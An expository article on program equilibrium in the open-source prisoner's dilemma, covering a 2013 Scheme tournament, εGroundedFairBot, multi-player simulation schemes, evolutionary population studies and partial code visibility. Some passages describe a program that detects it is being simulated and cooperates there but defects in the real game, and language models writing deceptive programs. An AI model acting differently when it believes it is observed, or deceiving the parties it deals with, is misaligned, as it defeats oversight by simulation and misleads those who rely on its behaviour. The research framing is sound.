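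Defection scored well against this set of programs. Selbram's program earned 34 points by defecting in every game, which means that seven of its 20 opponents cooperated with it. Conditional cooperators met too few others of their kind to do better. Selbram had designed the program to simulate its opponent and copy the result, with an extra check on how the opponent handled source code, but it defected every time because so few opponents passed this check. Selbram wrote afterwards, "I expected a lot more MimicBot variants and mutual cooperations".

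### What the contestants did instead of searching for proofs

None of the programs described by contestants searched for proofs. Several ran the opponent's code with Scheme's built-in "eval" command and used a timer to stop simulations that took too long. Others looked for particular words in the opponent's code. The last-place entry cooperated with any program that contained the word "quine" or contained neither "eval" nor "thread".

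One contestant, nshepperd, wrote a program similar to PrudentBot that used simulations instead of proofs. It crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran other code, and it scored 25. Three people submitted CooperateBots, but his program could not exploit them because he had removed the test that would have let it do so, fearing that other programs would punish this.

Quinn's program exploited the time limit by waiting nine seconds. An opponent that simulated it twice needed 18 seconds, ran out of time and got 0 instead of 1. This didn't directly benefit Quinn, but it lowered the opponent's total, which matters in a contest with a single winner. In the original dilemma, an owner has no reason to lower the other player's payoff.

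Another reader planned but never finished an entry that would estimate how likely its own move was to affect the opponent's, and cooperate if the probability was at least 1/2. He reached this rule independently from the same payoffs, and it is nearly the condition p_C − p_D > 1/2 from the discussion of defaults.

### Simulation that comes to an end

Timers prevent an endless chain of simulations, but they leave both programs at their defaults. Caspar Oesterheld published a better solution in 2019, an agent called εGroundedFairBot, where ε is a small probability:

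```
εGroundedFairBot, given the source code of an opponent:
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        run opponent(εGroundedFairBot) and return its move
```

When two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level the chain stops with probability ε, so it eventually stops with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move. The two programs therefore always cooperate, with no proof budget or threshold.

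The chain contains exactly n simulations with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, which gives an average of (1 − ε)/ε. A smaller ε makes the chain longer but gives less away to a defector:

| ε | Average simulations | Simulations reached in 1% of games | Owner's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 44 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 459 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 4,603 | 0.999 |

If each level takes a millisecond, the program with ε = 0.01 needs a tenth of a second on average. A program with ε = 0.001 would exceed the tournament's ten-second limit in about one game in 22,000.

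Unlike DupocBot, this agent is slightly exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Exploiting it doesn't pay, however. If an opponent cooperates with probability q, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's average payoff is

2[ε + (1 − ε)q] + (1 − q) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

For ε below 1/2, this rises with q and reaches its maximum of 2 when the opponent always cooperates, so two copies form a program equilibrium.

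Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof search because it is easy to program and also works on code that is hard to analyse, such as a large neural network. For example, simulating RoundaboutBot would show within a few hours that it cooperates, which DupocBot(10⁹) cannot prove. But simulating a program takes at least as long as running it, so simulation is useless against DupocBot itself, whose search would run past any deadline.

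Simulation also works only if the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game. A program that could recognize a simulation might cooperate there and defect in the real game, which would score 3 against εGroundedFairBot almost every time. This can't happen in the theory, where a program's move depends only on the code and random numbers it receives. But programs in Scheme had access to clocks and other side channels, and some contestants looked for ways to use them.

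### More than two players

When the agent has to simulate two opponents, the simulations may never end. Each one starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. If one random draw decides whether a program simulates both of the others, the process ends with probability ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% for ε = 0.01.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the explosion but loses information, as Cooper and colleagues show with a three-player game. Each player gets 6 if all cooperate, but player 2 can raise its payoff to 11 by defecting. Player 1 can respond by taking 3 units from player 2, but that still leaves player 2 with 8. Player 2's payoff falls to 5 only if player 3 defects too. If player 1 simulates player 3 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 broke the agreement or is punishing player 2, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

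Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. Call this count T. If T is 0, the program moves at once. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on shortened copies of the sequence with counts from 0 to T − 1. The simulated moves form the history of an imaginary repeated game, and the program chooses its move based on that whole history. The process must end because every simulation has a smaller count than the program that started it.

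With shared random numbers, such programs can reach every achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the others can hold it down to. This nearly matches Tennenholtz's theorem, without his reliance on identical texts. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs achieve his full result without shared random numbers. They do prove a version of it, still without shared random numbers, for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The prisoner's dilemma used here is such a game, because a player gets two units if the other cooperates plus one unit for defecting.

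The programs can take a very long time to run. If n programs follow the algorithm literally, a count of T requires (n + 1)ᵀ program runs. With two players and ε = 0.1, T is 20 or more in about 12% of games, and each of those games takes more than three billion runs. Storing and reusing results would avoid most of this work, since only nT of the simulations are distinct.

### Eight programs in a changing population

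A tournament's result depends on which programs enter, so Duclaux and colleagues studied which programs survive when successful ones multiply. They used the payoffs mentioned earlier, in which mutual defection is worth 0 and cooperating with a defector is worth −1.

The main set of programs contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that simulate the opponent against fixed test programs. Two of the four, DBot and EBot, appeared earlier. The other two are TitForTatBot, which makes the move that the opponent would make against CooperateBot, and OBot, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. Some of the programs come from the 2013 tournament. The study uses the moves already proved for large, equal budgets.

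In the model, programs meet at random. If a program makes up a share x of the population, its share changes at the rate

x × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff).

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every possible mixture equally likely. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, the survivors were CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot, which all cooperate with each other and so earn the same payoff. DupocBot survived in every run, with a final population share between 15% and 100%.

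Mutual defection and one mixture of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot that cooperates in 11 of 18 games are still equilibria in this set. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. This minimum follows from considering the two programs that could gain most against such a population.

- DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the other two. It must not earn more than 2, so 3c ≤ 2.
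- OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DupocBot, so 2c + 3t ≤ 2.

Under these conditions, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can together reach at most c = 2/3 and t = 2/9, which leaves p = 1/9. DupocBot is necessary because it defects against both invaders.

The result changes little with the set of programs, or with the assumption about the pairs whose outcome depends on an undecided failure certificate:

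| Programs | Assumption about certificates | Populations reaching full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Eight programs | do not fit | 100% |
| Without CupodBot | do not fit | 100% |
| With CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot | do not fit | 97.5% |
| With the two trolls, CIMCIC and DIMDID | do not fit | 100% |
| Eight programs | fit | 95.9% |

DupocTrollBot explains most of the failures in the third row. It cooperates with DefectBot, which gets 3, and defects against DupocBot, which gets 0. Adding CIMCIC restores full cooperation because DupocTrollBot does not defect against CIMCIC.

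In the last row, 41 populations were still defecting when the simulation stopped. DupocBot can invade a population of DefectBots, but very slowly. It earns 2 only when it meets another DupocBot, so when it makes up a share x of the population, its advantage is about 2x. Starting from a share of one in a billion, it needs roughly 500 million units of time to become common, and the longest simulations ran for a billion units.

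Two features of the model favour cooperation. First, every set of programs includes DupocBot, usually with a substantial share of the random starting mixture, whereas the 2013 tournament apparently had no proof-based programs. Second, the model deducts nothing from DupocBot's score for its proof search. Garrabrant's simulations, which did penalise proofs, produced cycles instead of a stable population.

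### When a program sees only part of its opponent's code

Duclaux and colleagues also let programs receive incomplete information. Each program gets a list of probabilities, one for each program the opponent might have submitted, instead of the opponent's code. The list depends only on the program the opponent actually submitted.

If neither program has any information about the other, the players face the ordinary dilemma and both defect. The same happens with partial information, even if only one player can switch programs undetected, as Alice could when Bob's program could not read hers. Call that player Row and the other Column. Row defects in every equilibrium, because otherwise Row could switch to a defecting program that Column's program can't distinguish from the original. Column's program would respond as before, and Row would gain one unit. Column must defect too, because cooperating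 with a defector earns −1, while DefectBot would earn at least 0 against Row's program.

The proof covers only equilibria in which each owner submits one particular program. If Column chose a program at random, Row's program could receive several different lists. The lookalike is guaranteed to defect on only one of them and might make worse moves on the others.

For deviations to be undetectable, each group of programs that the opponent cannot tell apart must also contain at least one that cooperates and one that defects on any given information. Each group therefore needs at least two programs, so eight programs can form at most four such groups.

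### How much does a program have to see?

For their experiments, Duclaux and colleagues adapted the eight programs to cases where a program is uncertain which opponent it faces. An adapted program applies its usual rule to each possible opponent and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a required level of confidence. Unlike the original, the adapted DupocBot can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be one of the less likely possibilities.

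The lists give more probability to programs that resemble the actual opponent. One version measures resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs make different moves. The other counts the structural changes needed to turn one program's code into the other's. Visibility is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a random draw from the list removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a visibility of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

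Full cooperation appears at these levels of visibility:

| Required confidence | Signals about behaviour | Signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change from defection to cooperation is abrupt. With 80% confidence and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium at a visibility of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of behavioural signals, where they cycle and cooperate in about a fifth of games.

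Programs that demand certainty need full visibility. With anything less, every list of possible opponents includes DefectBot with some probability, so the probabilities of the acceptable opponents add up to less than 100%.

The other thresholds result from how the adapted programs use their information, not from the theorem about undetectable deviations. At any visibility above zero, each of the eight programs produces a different list, so a program that compared the exact numbers with a table could identify its opponent. The adapted programs don't do this, and a better-designed program might cooperate at much lower visibility.

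The thresholds also depend on the assumption that failure certificates do not fit. If they do fit, full cooperation still appears at high visibility, but at the higher confidence levels it also appears in some ranges of low visibility, with gaps in between. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more visibility generally helps cooperation. More visibility lets programs detect more deviations, but it also changes the information they receive, which may change their moves.

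### Programs written by language models

Duclaux and colleagues fixed their programs in advance, whereas Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write them. They first tested how well leading models could predict a program's behavior and classify its strategy. They then had models submit programs to play each other, both in pairs and in evolving populations, and examined the resulting approximate program equilibria. Some programs simply maximized their owner's payoff, while others cooperated or used deceptive tactics.

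The models played repeatedly and could change their programs between games. Their cooperation may come partly from the prospect of later rounds, as it does for tit for tat, so it is weaker evidence about the one-shot game than the theorems on DupocBot. A deceptive program profits when its reader misjudges what the code will do. DupocBot is protected from this mistake because it relies on sound proofs, but a language model that reads the code can predict its behavior wrongly.
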